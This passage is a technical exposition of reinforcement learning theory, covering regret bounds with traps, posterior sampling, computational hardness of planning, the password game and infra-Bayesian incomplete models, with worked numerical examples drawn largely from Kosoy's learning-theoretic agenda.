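This allows λ to be about 5 per cent. A smaller margin means less exploration and slower learning. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives an algorithm whose regret is mainly of order √T/d, where d is the baseline's margin, so halving d doubles the regret. A second algorithm improves this to √T/ρ, where ρ is the largest margin that any policy has. It doesn't need ρ as an input and, with high probability, stays within the damage limit in every episode. In the example d is 0.05, but if the safest policy caused damage of only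 0.02, ρ would be 0.08.

These guarantees limit the expected damage but don't rule out a disaster. In the example, the agent may run the untested policy in one episode out of 20, even though that policy could cause the worst possible damage every time. This is acceptable if the damage is bounded and the next episode starts afresh. If the damage is permanent, the agent faces the same problem as in the two-button example, only less often.

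### Assuming that the world is favourable

An agent that relies on an adviser or a safe baseline needs a source for it. Children learn about many dangers from their parents, who learned from their own parents, but humanity as a whole had nobody to ask. In 2018 Kosoy suggested that humanity avoided traps mainly because it lives in a favourable environment and in some sense knows this. A small group could rarely do anything that would ruin everyone, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history might therefore very roughly resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode.

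The critic thought it clear that people avoid traps by thinking. They stopped using CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. Both took knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. It would be absurd to start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that CFCs were weak evidence, because they didn't allow a small group to destroy humanity and governments acted only after some of the damage was visible. She added that billions of years of trial and error in evolution have not produced a gene that destroyed all life. The critic replied that most species have died out, and that a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would hardly count as a success.

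Humanity's survival so far doesn't show whether the world is favourable or humanity has been lucky in a dangerous one. If it had fallen into a fatal trap, nobody would be left to discuss it, so survivors would see the same unbroken record in both cases.

Thinking, however, also depends on a favourable world, because it prevents a disaster only if the evidence needed to foresee it is available beforehand. In reply to the critic, Kosoy proposed a condition of roughly this kind, in which evolution, then humanity, then individuals explore the world, each with more power than the one before, and each learns enough to keep the next out of most traps. The two buttons violate this condition because no earlier experience reveals which is which.

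The condition is hard to state exactly without making it trivial. Kosoy noticed that every learnable class meets the requirement that some basic policy avoids the traps in every environment of the class, since the basic policy can be the learning algorithm itself. The requirement is informative only with a further restriction, for instance that the basic policy is computationally simple.

Kosoy also sketched a prior that favours environments in which an agent can learn. The critic compared this to assuming that objects magically end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity. The critic preferred to start from features of physics that make disasters avoidable, such as the fact that most effects stay local. Kosoy thought such features amounted to saying that humanity can undo its mistakes as long as nobody disturbs the world too much. This is more believable than assuming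 that all mistakes are reversible, but least believable for a very powerful agent. The critic had no objection to studying favourable environments, but would not consider an algorithm safe to run in our world just because it works in them.

### Keeping only Bayes-optimality

Kosoy asked the critic what assumption would exclude the two-button environments. The critic answered that we shouldn't exclude either, and returned to proposing a fixed prior. Kosoy agreed that one could drop regret bounds from the definition of intelligence and still use them to show that an AI system acquires human knowledge and values. But she thought dropping them from the definition would be a mistake, partly because even approximate Bayes-optimality is so hard to compute when there are traps.

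The critic's position handles the two buttons better than any of the alternatives. A Bayes-optimal agent presses the button it considers more likely to be good, and no other policy is better given its evidence. A prior also allows for degrees of belief in the hell world, whereas a regret bound either includes that world in the class or excludes it. The agent deciding whether to raise its arm keeps it down if it gives the hell world a probability above 1 per cent and raises it if the probability is lower.

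The drawback is that the theory no longer guarantees that an agent will learn, even where it could do so safely, as in the ordinary world.

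## Checking how fast the agent learns and what it must compute

A sublinear regret bound is possible once traps are ruled out, but the agent may still learn so slowly that the bound is useless over any realistic lifetime. The agent may also need more computation than anyone could provide. Anyone judging a theory by its bounds therefore has to put numbers into them and work out what the agent must compute.

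### Putting numbers into a bound

Standard bounds for Markov decision processes depend on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps T and the diameter D. The diameter is the expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route, for the pair of states where this takes longest:

D = max_(s≠s′) min_π E[steps from s to s′ under π]

If the agent can never return to some state, D is infinite, so a finite diameter rules out traps.

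In 2010, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published UCRL2, an algorithm that acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that is statistically plausible given its observations. Its regret is at most of order D·S·√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT) in every environment of this size. If D is 10, S is 20, A is 5 and T is a million, the upper bound is about 447,000 and the lower bound about 32,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The largest possible total reward is a million, so the upper bound seems to guarantee the agent more than half of it.

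A rough calculation shows where the factors in the upper bound come from. After N tries of an action in some state, the agent's estimates of the S next-state probabilities are off by a total of order √(S/N). A wrong prediction about the next state can lose the agent about D steps' worth of reward, so it loses around D·√(S/N) on that step. If the T steps are spread evenly over the S·A state-action pairs, the 1/√N terms add up to about 2√(SAT). Multiplying by D·√S gives a total loss of order D·S·√(AT).

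The logarithms are enough to make this bound useless in the example. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, prove a similar bound for an agent that lives through episodes of τ steps, and they write the logarithm out:

τ · S · √(A · T · log(SAT))

With τ = 10 in place of the diameter, the logarithm is about 18. Multiplying 447,000 by the logarithm's square root, 4.3, gives 1.9 million. This is almost twice the largest possible reward, and the formula still leaves out a constant.

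The proof shows how slowly the agent's knowledge becomes reliable. It allows each set of estimated probabilities a margin of error of

√(14 · S · log(2SAmt) / N)

where m is the number of episodes and t the number of steps so far. If the agent has spread its million steps evenly, it has tried each of the 100 combinations 10,000 times, and the margin is still about 0.93. The largest error possible on this scale is 2. Osband and colleagues say they made no attempt to get the best constant here.

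With a constant of 1, the bound would fall below the trivial limit of T after about 4 million steps and guarantee regret below a tenth of T after about 490 million. A constant of 10 would make both figures more than a hundred times larger, because the bound grows only with the square root of T.

None of this shows that the algorithms are slow. In the simulations by Osband and colleagues, posterior sampling did much better than UCRL2, although the two have similar bounds. Such a bound mainly shows how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. For example, if the number of states doubles, the upper bound doubles, while the lower bound rises by about 40 per cent.

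### Taking account of what the agent knows

These bounds are the same for an agent that knows almost everything about its environment and one that knows nothing. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a bound for lever problems that takes prior knowledge into account. With K levers and T pulls, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most

√(½ · K · H · T)

where H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which lever is best. If p_a is the probability that lever a is best, then H = −Σ p_a · ln p_a.

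If eight levers are equally likely to be best, H is ln 8, or about 2.08. Over 10,000 pulls the bound is about 288, or 3 per cent of the largest possible reward, with all constants and logarithmic factors included. If the agent instead starts with a 93 per cent probability that one lever is best and 1 per cent for each of the others, H falls to 0.39 and the bound to about 125.

The proof connects the agent's losses to what it learns. Let d_a be the difference between lever a's expected reward if it is the best one and its expected reward under the agent's current beliefs. A posterior sampler pulls each lever with the probability that it is best, so its expected loss on one pull is Σ p_a · d_a. One can show that the same pull reduces the entropy by at least 2 · Σ p_a² · d_a² on average. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

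(expected loss)² ≤ ½ · K · (expected information gained)

A pull with a large loss must therefore be informative, and the agent can't gain more than H of information in total. Adding up the losses over T pulls gives the bound. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) describes the same method for larger problems, with a quantity called the information ratio in place of ½K. Kosoy's *Entropic Regret I* bounds the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling in deterministic environments in terms of the prior's entropy and a measure of the hypothesis class's dimension.

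These results suggest an attractive goal for a theory of agency. If the difficulty of learning depends on how much there is to learn, an agent should quickly master any environment that has a short description.

### The password game

Kosoy shows in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this hope is too optimistic. Suppose a terminal has a 20-bit password, and the agent enters a 0 or a 1 at each step. After 20 digits, it gets in if they are all correct. If not, it starts again from the first digit. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends inside and nothing otherwise.

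There are about a million possible passwords, so an agent that never repeats a guess needs 524,000 attempts on average, or about 10 million steps. The environment contains no traps, and the agent could get from any state to any other in fewer than 40 steps if it knew the password. The environment also has a short description, because specifying the password adds only 20 bits to the rules.

A natural bound would have the form

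ℓ^α · D^β · T^δ

where ℓ is the length of the environment's description, D is its diameter, α and β are any constants, and δ is less than 1. For a password of n bits, ℓ is about n and D is just under 2n. In 2^n steps, the agent has time for only 2^n/n attempts, so its chance of getting in is at most 1/n, and it loses nearly all the available reward. For large n, this loss exceeds any bound of the proposed form, because 2^n grows faster than any power of n multiplied by 2^(δn).

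With α = β = 1 and δ = ½, for instance, the formula gives about 800,000 for a 20-bit password at T = 2²⁰, but the agent's average regret is at least 996,000. For a 40-bit password at T = 2⁴⁰, the regret is over 300 times the formula's value, so adjusting the constant can't make the bound hold.

The game doesn't contradict the established bounds, because their other factors are enormous here. Every partly entered password is a separate state, which makes S about a million. Even without constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound becomes informative only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, long after an agent that tried every password in turn would have got in. If we treat each password as a lever, the entropy is only 13.9 nats, but K is over a million. A wrong guess rules out only one password, so it gives the agent almost no information. If the terminal rejected each wrong digit at once, the agent would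 learn the same 20 bits with about ten mistakes on average.

One response is to accept a factor of 2^ℓ in the bound. The bound then holds for the password game, but it also allows an agent to take exponentially long to learn things it could learn quickly, such as the laws of motion in a simple physical system.

Kosoy proposes instead to count the password as chance, so that not knowing it doesn't add to the agent's regret. To separate chance from ignorance, she uses an idea from the theory of data compression. She describes an environment as a program together with an input, and allows only descriptions that are nearly as short as possible. The length of the shortest program among them, called the sophistication, measures how much structure the environment has. For the terminal, the program contains the rules and the input contains the password.

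Writing ℓ_s for the number of structured bits and ℓ_r for the remaining random ones, she hopes for a bound of the form

ℓ_s^α · 2^(η·ℓ_r) · D^β · T^δ

with η another constant. The time to learn structure would then grow only as a power of its length, while random details could still take exponentially long. Nobody has proved such a bound, and Kosoy notes that the result may depend on how close to the shortest length a description has to be.

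Her proposal deals well with the terminal, but a random description doesn't always make an environment hard to learn. Suppose somebody has written the random password on a label next to the keyboard. An agent could read it in a few steps, yet the proposed bound still allows an exponential delay, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that reads the label from one that keeps guessing. A better bound would also have to depend on what evidence is available, as Russo and Van Roy's information ratio does.

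### Planning with uncertain beliefs

The password game is slow however much computing power the agent has. Other problems require few observations but a great deal of computation.

If the agent knows its environment, it can plan backwards from the last step. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps to go, it considers each action in each state at each step and averages over 20 possible next states, which takes about 20,000 small calculations. An agent that doesn't know its environment must also consider how each observation would change its beliefs. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, write the value of state s under beliefs b, with h steps to go, as

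V_h(b, s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | b, s, a) · V_(h−1)(b′, s′) ]

where R is the reward and b′ is what the agent would believe after seeing s′. Each step has 100 possible combinations of action and next state, so ten steps have 10²⁰ possible sequences. Some of them lead to the same beliefs, but Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, note that the number of belief states still grows exponentially with the amount of history the agent retains.

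Lever problems with a single state are an exception. Kolter and Ng point out that they can be solved exactly and efficiently by computing a separate index for each lever. Brunskill also finds, in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, that one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently in many problems where the environment is one of a finite set of possible worlds.

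*Computational complexity of RL with traps* takes the prior to be an explicit list of Markov decision processes, with every transition probability and reward written out. Kosoy calls approximating Bayes-optimality "weakly feasible" in this setting if an algorithm comes arbitrarily close to it as γ approaches 1, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This modest standard is useful only for a small number of small environments. A person could describe the earlier model with 20 objects on one page, but nobody could write out its 10²⁰ states.

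A strong form of feasibility would let the agent plan in a time that depends on the length of the short description. Kosoy hopes to achieve this by assuming more about the structure of environments. One of her candidates is a language for building large environments out of parts that don't interact and processes on different timescales. She reports that an algorithm can compute the optimal policy for an environment in this language in time polynomial in the length of its description. This solves the planning problem for a known environment, which is only part of what a learning agent needs.

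### Why traps make planning hard

With traps, even weak feasibility cannot be achieved in general, assuming that no efficient algorithm exists for NP-hard problems. In a note added to *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy makes the hardness result mentioned earlier more precise, stating that with N deterministic hypotheses, the problem is NP-hard when the permitted error is of order 1/N.

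We can see why from an NP-hard puzzle called satisfiability. The puzzle consists of yes-or-no questions and a list of conditions, such as "yes to question 1 or no to question 4". The task is to find answers that satisfy every condition.

Suppose an agent passes a row of checkpoints and answers one of the questions at each. It has N equally likely hypotheses, one for each condition. Under a given hypothesis, the agent goes to heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 per step forever, as soon as one of its answers satisfies the corresponding condition. If it passes the last checkpoint without satisfying the condition, it goes to hell, where it gets 0 forever.

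While the agent is still walking, it sees only the next checkpoint, whichever hypothesis is true, so its policy amounts to a fixed list of answers. For a patient agent, a list's expected utility is the share of conditions it satisfies. If some list satisfies all of them, the best utility is 1, and any list that misses a condition gets at most 1 − 1/N. An algorithm that always came closer than 1/N to the optimum would therefore solve every solvable puzzle.

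The problem remains hard even if a much larger error is allowed. If each condition mentions three different questions, random answers satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above seven eighths, even for puzzles whose conditions can all be satisfied at once.

This argument depends on the traps. If hell led back to the first checkpoint, the agent could answer yes to everything on the first lap and no to everything on the second, and one of the two laps would satisfy the true condition, whatever it was.

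*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the hardness result as applying even to a small number of deterministic hypotheses, but exact planning is hard only if that number can grow with the size of the problem. An observation either refutes a deterministic hypothesis or leaves it standing, so an agent with N hypotheses can reach at most 2^N different sets of surviving hypotheses. With S observed states, exact planning has to consider at most S · 2^N combinations. For 20 states, this is 20,480 combinations with 10 hypotheses, which is easy, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ with 50 hypotheses.

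Kosoy suggests looking for the best approximation that an efficient algorithm can achieve. One could take a baseline policy, work out how much better the Bayes-optimal policy is, and ask what share of this improvement an efficient algorithm can guarantee. At the checkpoints, if the baseline already satisfies seven eighths of the conditions, Håstad's theorem means no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share. A useful result of this kind would therefore need to restrict the prior or the baseline.

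### Posterior sampling without traps

When there are no traps, posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs. Osband and colleagues study a version for repeated episodes of τ steps. At the start of each episode, the agent updates its beliefs, draws one Markov decision process from them, and follows the best policy for that process until the episode ends. With 20 states, 5 actions and episodes of ten steps, finding this policy takes 20,000 calculations, the same number as planning in a known environment. Drawing from the beliefs is easy if the prior is an explicit list, but Goo and Hong warn that it may be difficult for a general prior.

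The proof of the regret bound uses the fact that, given the agent's observations, the true process M* and the sampled process M_k have the same probability distribution. The best attainable value is therefore the same on average in both. If μ_k is the policy the agent follows in episode k, its expected regret in that episode is

E[V(μ_k, M_k) − V(μ_k, M*)]

This is the difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the sampled process and what it earns in the true one, so the calculation no longer involves the optimal policy for the true process.

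The unknown lever from earlier illustrates the identity, with a 5 per cent chance that the lever is good and episodes of one pull. The agent loses 0.5 if it samples the wrong hypothesis, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, so its expected regret is 0.0475. On the other side of the equation, the agent pulls the unknown lever with probability 0.05, when the sampled hypothesis predicts 1 and the true average is 0.05. The expected difference is 0.05 × 0.95, again 0.0475. (When the agent pulls the known lever, the prediction is exactly right.)

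The rest of the proof adds up the agent's prediction errors over the states it visits, much as in the rough calculation for UCRL2. The bound holds for any prior, but it limits only Bayesian regret. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) explains the connection with optimistic algorithms more generally. An optimistic algorithm's regret depends on the particular confidence bounds it uses, whereas any sequence of confidence bounds can be used to limit the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling, which doesn't use them.

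Osband and colleagues point out that posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal and does not directly approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour. A posterior sampler waits 20 draws on average before trying the unknown lever, however patient it is, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent tries it at once or never. But the shortfall from Bayes-optimality is only part of Bayesian regret, so if regret per step goes to zero, the shortfall per step does too. This is why Kosoy can use posterior sampling as her example of weak feasibility without traps.

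Until recently, the bounds for posterior sampling with arbitrary priors were well above the best rate that any algorithm can guarantee. In 2026, Goo and Hong closed this gap for the rate at which regret grows. They allow the environment's rules to differ between the steps of an episode, and obtain a bound of order

τ · √(SAT)

ignoring logarithms. Their prior can link any part of the environment to any other, so that an observation in one state can change the agent's beliefs about all the rest. In the running example, this rate gives 100,000 for a million steps.

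The full theorem also contains a term that hardly grows with T but is very large from the start. Even if we set its unspecified constants to 1, the guarantee in the example becomes informative only after about 20 million episodes, or 200 million steps. Goo and Hong acknowledge that their bound isn't the best possible for short runs. An algorithm can therefore have the best possible rate and still lack a useful guarantee for runs of the length we care about.

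For environments whose transition probabilities are an unknown mixture of d known patterns, there is a proven regret bound of order d · τ · √T, which doesn't depend on the number of states. This would be valuable for the model with 20 objects, but it concerns only how much the agent has to observe. The theorem assumes that the agent can plan exactly in each sampled environment, and exact planning may still require going through all 10²⁰ states.

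### Approximating the Bayes-optimal policy directly

Kolter and Ng take another approach and compare their algorithm with the Bayes-optimal policy itself. At each step, the algorithm plans h steps ahead using its average beliefs about the transitions and assumes that these beliefs will never change. It makes up for this by adding a bonus to the reward of each action:

2h² / (1 + n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, including imaginary tries that represent its prior.

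The bonus stands in for the value of learning. After n tries, one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so what the agent learns from it can't be worth more than the bonus. The algorithm therefore overestimates each action's value to a Bayes-optimal agent, and the overestimate shrinks as the agent gains experience.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's expected reward over the next h steps is within ε of the Bayes-optimal amount on all but a limited number of steps, of order

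(S · A · h⁶ / ε²) · log(SA/δ)

This number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but with 20 states, 5 actions, h = 10, δ = 0.05 and an allowed shortfall of 1 out of a possible 10, it is already about 760 million, ignoring constant factors.

An algorithm can be near Bayes-optimal in this sense without having low regret. Kolter and Ng also prove that if an algorithm's bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is an environment in which, with probability above 15 per cent, it does worse than the best policy by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps. Their own bonus shrinks like 1/n. They see this as a reasonable consequence of planning only h steps ahead, since exploration isn't worthwhile if its benefits come later than that. The impatient agent that never tries the unknown lever shows the same conflict between Bayes-optimality and low regret.

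The guarantee allows traps in the environment, but it is consistent with the hardness result. Kolter and Ng represent the agent's beliefs about each combination of state and action separately, whereas the hypotheses at the checkpoints link all the answers together. Their theorem also doesn't limit when the bad steps occur or how much damage they do. As with asymptotic optimality, pressing the wrong one of the two buttons would count as a single bad step, and the theorem allows 760 million.

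## Checking what happens when every hypothesis is wrong

The bounds discussed so far assume realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes such assumptions as often unrealistic, especially for agents in the physical world. The world is too complicated for the agent to simulate, as noted earlier. It also contains the agent itself, and often other agents that are just as complicated and try to predict what this agent will do. If a hypothesis predicted the agent's next action exactly, the agent could look up the prediction and do something else.

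### A perfect record on the wrong class

Matolcsi shows in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that an agent's low regret on a broad class does not guarantee even reasonable performance just outside it.

At each step, an agent chooses X, which has a loss of 0, or Y, which has a loss of 1. It then observes a 0 or a 1, which its choice doesn't influence. All its hypotheses are lever problems, in which the chance of observing a 1 depends only on the current action. The agent plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and switches to X for good when the pattern breaks.

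Under every hypothesis the pattern soon breaks. The worst case is a fair coin, where the agent plays Y for two steps on average. Its normalised regret is then

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ/2)

which is about 2 per cent at γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as γ approaches 1. But if the observations really do alternate forever, the agent plays Y forever, and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

If we added hypotheses with a few hidden states, one of them would predict the alternating pattern. But the agent could then have the same weakness on another sequence, such as one with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square larger than 1 (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on). No environment with finitely many states generates this sequence. The world could easily produce it, but the agent's hypotheses assign it such a low probability that a regret bound hardly penalises the agent for mishandling it.

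Bayes-optimality helps only a little. If the agent is sure its actions don't affect the observations, and considers every finite sequence of observations possible, it never plays Y, because Y adds more to its loss whatever happens. If it suspects its actions might matter, its observations can mislead it. In Matolcsi's example, each observation of a 1 adds 10 to the loss, and the observations spell out a message in Morse code that promises 1,000 zeros if the agent plays Y until step 1,000. The promise is false, and a new message then makes a bigger one.

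With a suitable prior, the agent gives each new promise a probability of at least one half, because it has no other good explanation for the messages, so it keeps playing Y until about step 0.18/(1 − γ). Those steps carry about 16 per cent of the total weight, however patient the agent is. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, so the class is learnable, but the agent still wastes those steps.

This prior is contrived, and one that favours simple hypotheses may do better. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that if every even bit of a sequence is 0, Solomonoff induction learns to predict those bits, even when no program could generate the others. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody knew whether it also learns the right probability if each even bit has an 80 per cent chance of being 0, and neither case involves actions.

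### Paying for the distance from the truth

One repair is to let the bound grow with the agent's error. An agnostic regret bound has the form

Reg_T(π, μ) ≤ f(T) + c · T · d(μ, H)

where f is sublinear, c is a constant and d(μ, H) is the distance from the true environment μ to the nearest hypothesis in the class H. If that hypothesis is wrong by at most 0.01 at every step and c is 1, the agent eventually loses no more than about 1 per cent of the largest possible reward. This is much better than no guarantee, but it doesn't follow automatically from an ordinary bound. Someone has to design the algorithm to tolerate errors and prove that it does.

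Appel and Kosoy have two reservations about results of this kind. Most concern algorithms that estimate the value of actions without modelling the environment. They also typically require the nearest hypothesis to be accurate in every state, whereas realistic models are inaccurate in some states. A household robot could have an excellent model of the kitchen and a useless one of the garden. The distance between its model and the true environment would then be large, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing, even if the robot never left the kitchen.

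A sequence of 1,000 bits illustrates another difficulty. Every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and something the agent can't model determines the odd-numbered bits. The agent predicts each bit before seeing it and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Suppose the agent's hypothesis nearest the truth contains the copying rule but treats the odd bits as tosses of a fair coin. The probability it assigns to each odd bit is then off by 0.5.

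With c = 1, the agnostic bound therefore allows a loss of at least 500 compared with an agent that knows the whole sequence. An agent that guesses all 1,000 bits at random also loses 500 on average, so the bound doesn't require the agent to learn the rule. Averaging the error over all steps would halve the allowed loss to 250, the amount an agent loses if it copies the even bits and guesses the odd ones. But an average error is harder to use when the agent's own actions determine which situations it faces.

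### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis contain the copying rule and say nothing at all about the odd bits. Such a hypothesis is an incomplete model. Mathematically, it is the set Θ of all environments that satisfy the rule, and the value of a policy under it is the least that the policy earns in any of them:

V(π, Θ) = min_(μ∈Θ) V(π, μ)

The best policy for Θ makes this minimum as large as possible, and regret compares the agent with that policy:

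Reg(π, Θ) = max_π′ V(π′, Θ) − V(π, Θ)

If the true environment belongs to Θ, the agent gets at least the value of the best policy for Θ, minus its regret. This guarantee requires only that some hypothesis is true, even if it describes the environment incompletely. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on all of them does at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

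In the sequence of bits, an agent that knows the rule and doesn't randomise is guaranteed 500 correct predictions. It gets every even bit right, and in the worst case it gets every odd bit wrong. If the bits are fixed beforehand, the agent can toss a coin for each odd bit and expect 750 correct predictions. If the odd bits can depend on the agent's guesses, including the results of the coin tosses, the agent is again guaranteed only 500.

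The agent can also learn the rule. Suppose it starts with 1,024 candidate rules, including the correct one, that each predict every even bit from the earlier bits, and it always follows the majority of the surviving rules. Each mistake on an even bit eliminates at least half of them, so the agent makes at most ten mistakes and predicts at least 490 of the 500 even bits correctly. To be certain of including the true sequence, a class of deterministic sequences would need a hypothesis for each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns of odd bits.

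A Bayesian could instead treat the odd bits as coin tosses and still predict the even ones correctly, but it would be assuming more than it knows. An agent with only this hypothesis would accept every bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the next odd bit is 1, and would lose 200 if all 500 odd bits were 0. An agent with the incomplete model would decline these bets.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) connects this caution with a well-known experiment. People usually pay more for a bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and they do the same when they bet on black. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains both choices. If someone thinks only that this probability is between 40 and 60 per cent, a bet that pays $100 on either colour has a worst-case expected value of $40, compared with $50 for the known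 urn.

A class of incomplete models is learnable under the same condition as a class of environments, with this new regret in place of the old. With a prior w over the models, the analogue of a Bayes-optimal policy maximises

Σ_Θ w(Θ) · V(π, Θ)

The agent averages over its hypotheses and assumes the worst only about what each one leaves open. Matolcsi explains that the earlier link between the two standards still holds, by the same proof, so policies that maximise this average learn any learnable countable class if every model has a positive probability. The problem of traps also remains, because an ordinary environment is an incomplete model with one member. The example of the two buttons therefore still rules out a regret bound.

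Incomplete models can also protect an agent from sequences that none of them fully describes. In the earlier example of the sequence based on square numbers, each 1 observed costs 10 and playing Y costs 1. Suppose the agent has the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 contains a 0, with the remaining positions left open. If it always plays X, the worst sequence has a 1 at all the remaining positions, which make up two thirds of the total, and costs 6.67 per step. If it has a weakness for the square-based sequence, that sequence costs 7.08 per step, made up of 6.08 for the 1s observed and 1 for playing Y. The weakness raises the agent's worst-case cost from 6.67 to 7.08, so an agent with low regret can't have it.

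This is an improvement, but the standard is lower in another respect. Suppose all the odd bits are 0. An agent with low regret against the best simple policy in hindsight would soon predict them too and get nearly 1,000 bits right. The incomplete model guarantees only 500 unless the agent also has a hypothesis about the odd bits. Kosoy accepts this weaker notion of regret in order to assume less about the world.

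### From convergence to rates

The earliest result covered only prediction. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gave a method whose forecasts converge to every true incomplete model in a countable set. The method doesn't require specifying which models are true.

For an agent that acts, the simplest case is a lever problem in which each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each lever. If the number of levers is finite, such a class is always learnable by mostly pulling the lever with the best record, as described earlier. An adversary may vary the outcomes within the permitted sets, but it can't push the average reward of the lever with the best worst case below the minimum its model allows. If the agent is pulling another lever that yields less than this minimum, it switches. Ordinary algorithms for adversarial lever problems already achieve this,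 so the new theory matters mainly when there are too many levers to try one by one, or when actions have lasting effects.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* covers problems with many levers, or even infinitely many. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how they will divide them between the beach and the cinema, and the division may depend on the lights. In the model, the city tries to learn the unknown average, and the adversary chooses the division.

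From the hypotheses not yet ruled out, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward in the worst case it allows. It plays the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome rules out enough alternatives. Kosoy proves that the algorithm's regret over N rounds is of order √N, ignoring logarithms. The bound grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters, but not with the number of levers. If the hypotheses differ by a definite gap, regret grows only with a power of log N.

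These rates require each hypothesis to consist of linear equations for the average outcome. That excludes many natural rules, such as "this lever's average reward is at least 0.5". Kosoy reports that simple examples with such inequalities often have poor regret bounds.

In a more general theory, Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much an agent must lose in a round when its actions can't yet distinguish its beliefs from rival hypotheses. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the distinctions become finer, and the agent can estimate the models well enough, its regret is at most of order T^q for some q below 1. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. There is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. In one case, they show only that the best possible regret lies between the orders of T^(1/2) and T^(3/4), ignoring the regret that comes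 from estimating the models.

Their method forms beliefs by imitating a betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor and the odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant. A bettor with a true model profits whenever the market's odds conflict with that model, so the conflict can't last long. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the total error is at most about 12, however long the game lasts.

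One more bettor profits when the market overestimates reward. This bettor is needed because a forecast can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. For example, if the model implies only that a lever's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, the market could predict 0.9 forever without contradicting the model.

The theory also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to a set of possible distributions over next states and an adversary chooses among them. Over T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order

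H · √(S³ · A · T)

ignoring logarithms, where the reward in an episode is at most about 1. The best earlier bound, put on the same scale, was of order H · (S · A · T²)^(1/3). The new rate is better for long runs, but it becomes smaller than the old one only when T exceeds S⁷ · A. With 20 states and 5 actions, that takes 6.4 billion episodes, before constants and logarithms. With H = 10, the old bound becomes informative after about 100,000 episodes and the new one after 4 million. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can match its dependence on T is an open question.

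Some newer results concern prediction without actions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner may give several answers at once. It makes a mistake if none of them is correct or if the true hypothesis excludes any of them. For every class of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, of order √N or of order N, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses a related set-up, in which a prediction counts as a mistake only if the true hypothesis rules it out. By this standard, an agent that has learned the copying rule makes no mistakes, whatever the odd bits are.

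### The hot stove

Infra-Bayesianism was meant to capture how people learn simple regularities without understanding everything else, as when someone learns that a hot stove burns and stops touching it. Matolcsi argues that the theory's guarantees don't ensure even this kind of learning, and calls those for general environments "pretty weak".

In the story illustrating the argument, an agent knows that the stove burns and assumes the worst about everything else. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick and keeps its hands off the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than avoiding a burn. The agent is already doing better than its worst case, so it could touch the stove and still have low regret.

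A deterministic agent could guess 1 for every odd-numbered bit in the sequence. As long as all those guesses have been right, it predicts that each even-numbered bit will be the opposite of the one before. After its first wrong guess, it predicts that they will match. If the copying rule holds, the agent gets exactly one prediction right in each pair of bits before that wrong guess, and at least one in each pair from then on. It is therefore sure of 500 correct predictions, the most any deterministic agent can be sure of, so its regret under the copying rule is zero. Yet if all 1,000 bits are 1, it sees the rule hold 500 times and predicts the opposite every time.

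An ordinary regret bound for the true environment would rule this out, because the comparison agent would have the same good luck and also copy the even bits. With an incomplete model, the agent is compared only with what an agent could be sure of getting, so unexplained luck can offset its mistakes.

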